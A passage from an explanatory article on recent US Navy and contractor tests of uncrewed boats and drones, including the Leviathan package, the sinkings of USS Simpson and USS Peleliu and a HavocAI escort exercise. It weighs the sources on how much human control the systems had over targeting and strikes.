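The Navy has since combined the library with a control system, perception tools and automatic target recognition in a package called Leviathan. In an undated article, Defence Blog reported the Navy's announcement that eight small boats had run Leviathan "with minimal human input", which could mean one command at the start or an approval at every important step. The target-recognition software suggests a test similar to the 2016 harbor patrol, though the article does not describe any targets, weapons or pursuits, so it is unclear whether the boats labeled a vessel or acted on a label.

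The company Scientific Systems gave more detail about its own boats in a release that Seapower Magazine (2025) printed. It said that one remote operator sets the "mission rules, intent, and key authorities" and the boats coordinate the rest among themselves, even if they lose communications. How much the operator controls depends on which authorities count as key. If they include permission to pursue any vessel of a certain type, the operator could grant it before the boats leave port and never see the vessel they follow.

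The United States has also deployed uncrewed boats in its conflict with Iran, according to a March 2026 report linked in Seck's article. No known source connects those boats to CARACaS.

### The sinking of the Simpson

The Navy has also started using drones to strike ships. In September 2025 the warship Cooperstown launched four aerial drones and one uncrewed boat against the retired frigate USS Simpson in the Atlantic. Defense One's *The Navy used drones to sink a retired warship* (2026) reports that the group made three strikes as part of a larger live-fire exercise that sank the ship. The report does not show that the drones could have sunk the Simpson alone.

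A Navy spokesperson told Defense One that staff commanded the exercise mainly from an operations center ashore. A robotics coordinator there monitored each system, while the Cooperstown had no robotics specialist aboard. Defense One did not report who chose the points to hit, who authorized the strikes or how much of the steering the software did. People had chosen the Simpson itself as the target beforehand, so the drones did not have to distinguish an enemy from other traffic.

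Small Wars Journal's *Drone Swarm vs. US Navy Frigate* (2026) summarizes the same report but calls the drones an "autonomous swarm". Defense One's article does not support that description, since it does not discuss whether the drones cooperated or how autonomous they were. The summary also says that computers aboard the ship processed images of many vessels for targeting, but according to the Navy, delays kept those computers from processing much of the exercise data.

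In July 2026 the Navy used uncrewed attack boats against another retired ship, the USS Peleliu, during RIMPAC. A Navy video in Naval News' *U.S. Navy Deploys Ukraine-Style Kamikaze Sea Drones During Pacific SINKEX* shows one exploding at the waterline. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026) treats this as a first, which fits the Simpson account only if aerial drones made all three earlier strikes. Defense One does not say which drones made them. The video also does not show whether software or a person was steering the boat, because the two look the same from outside.

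### An escort like the one on the James River

In the closest recent parallel to the 2014 demonstration, six small boats made by HavocAI escorted an Army support vessel in the Pacific (Burgess, 2026, *HavocAI USVs With SAIC Routers Escort Army Ship in Exercises*). Paul Lwin, the company's head, discussed the escort in an interview with Burgess and showed him a video of a similar run, in which the nearest escort left the formation to meet an approaching "threat vessel". The threat vessel turned away, and the escort chased it as a "kamikaze" boat while the other boats closed up around the ship.

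Lwin said that the boats detected the vessel and worked out how to protect the ship "with no humans in the loop". If so, the software picked out the intruder, a job that a person had done on the James River. But Lwin sells the boats, and the article does not explain how the software judged the vessel to be a threat. In an exercise with one approaching vessel, a rule to meet anything that came close would have been enough.

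The article also does not report whether the pursuing boat carried explosives or who would have authorized it to hit the vessel. These boats can reach only 15 knots, so an attacker traveling at 30 knots could easily have outrun them. The Navy has also bought HavocAI boats, some for a task force in European waters.
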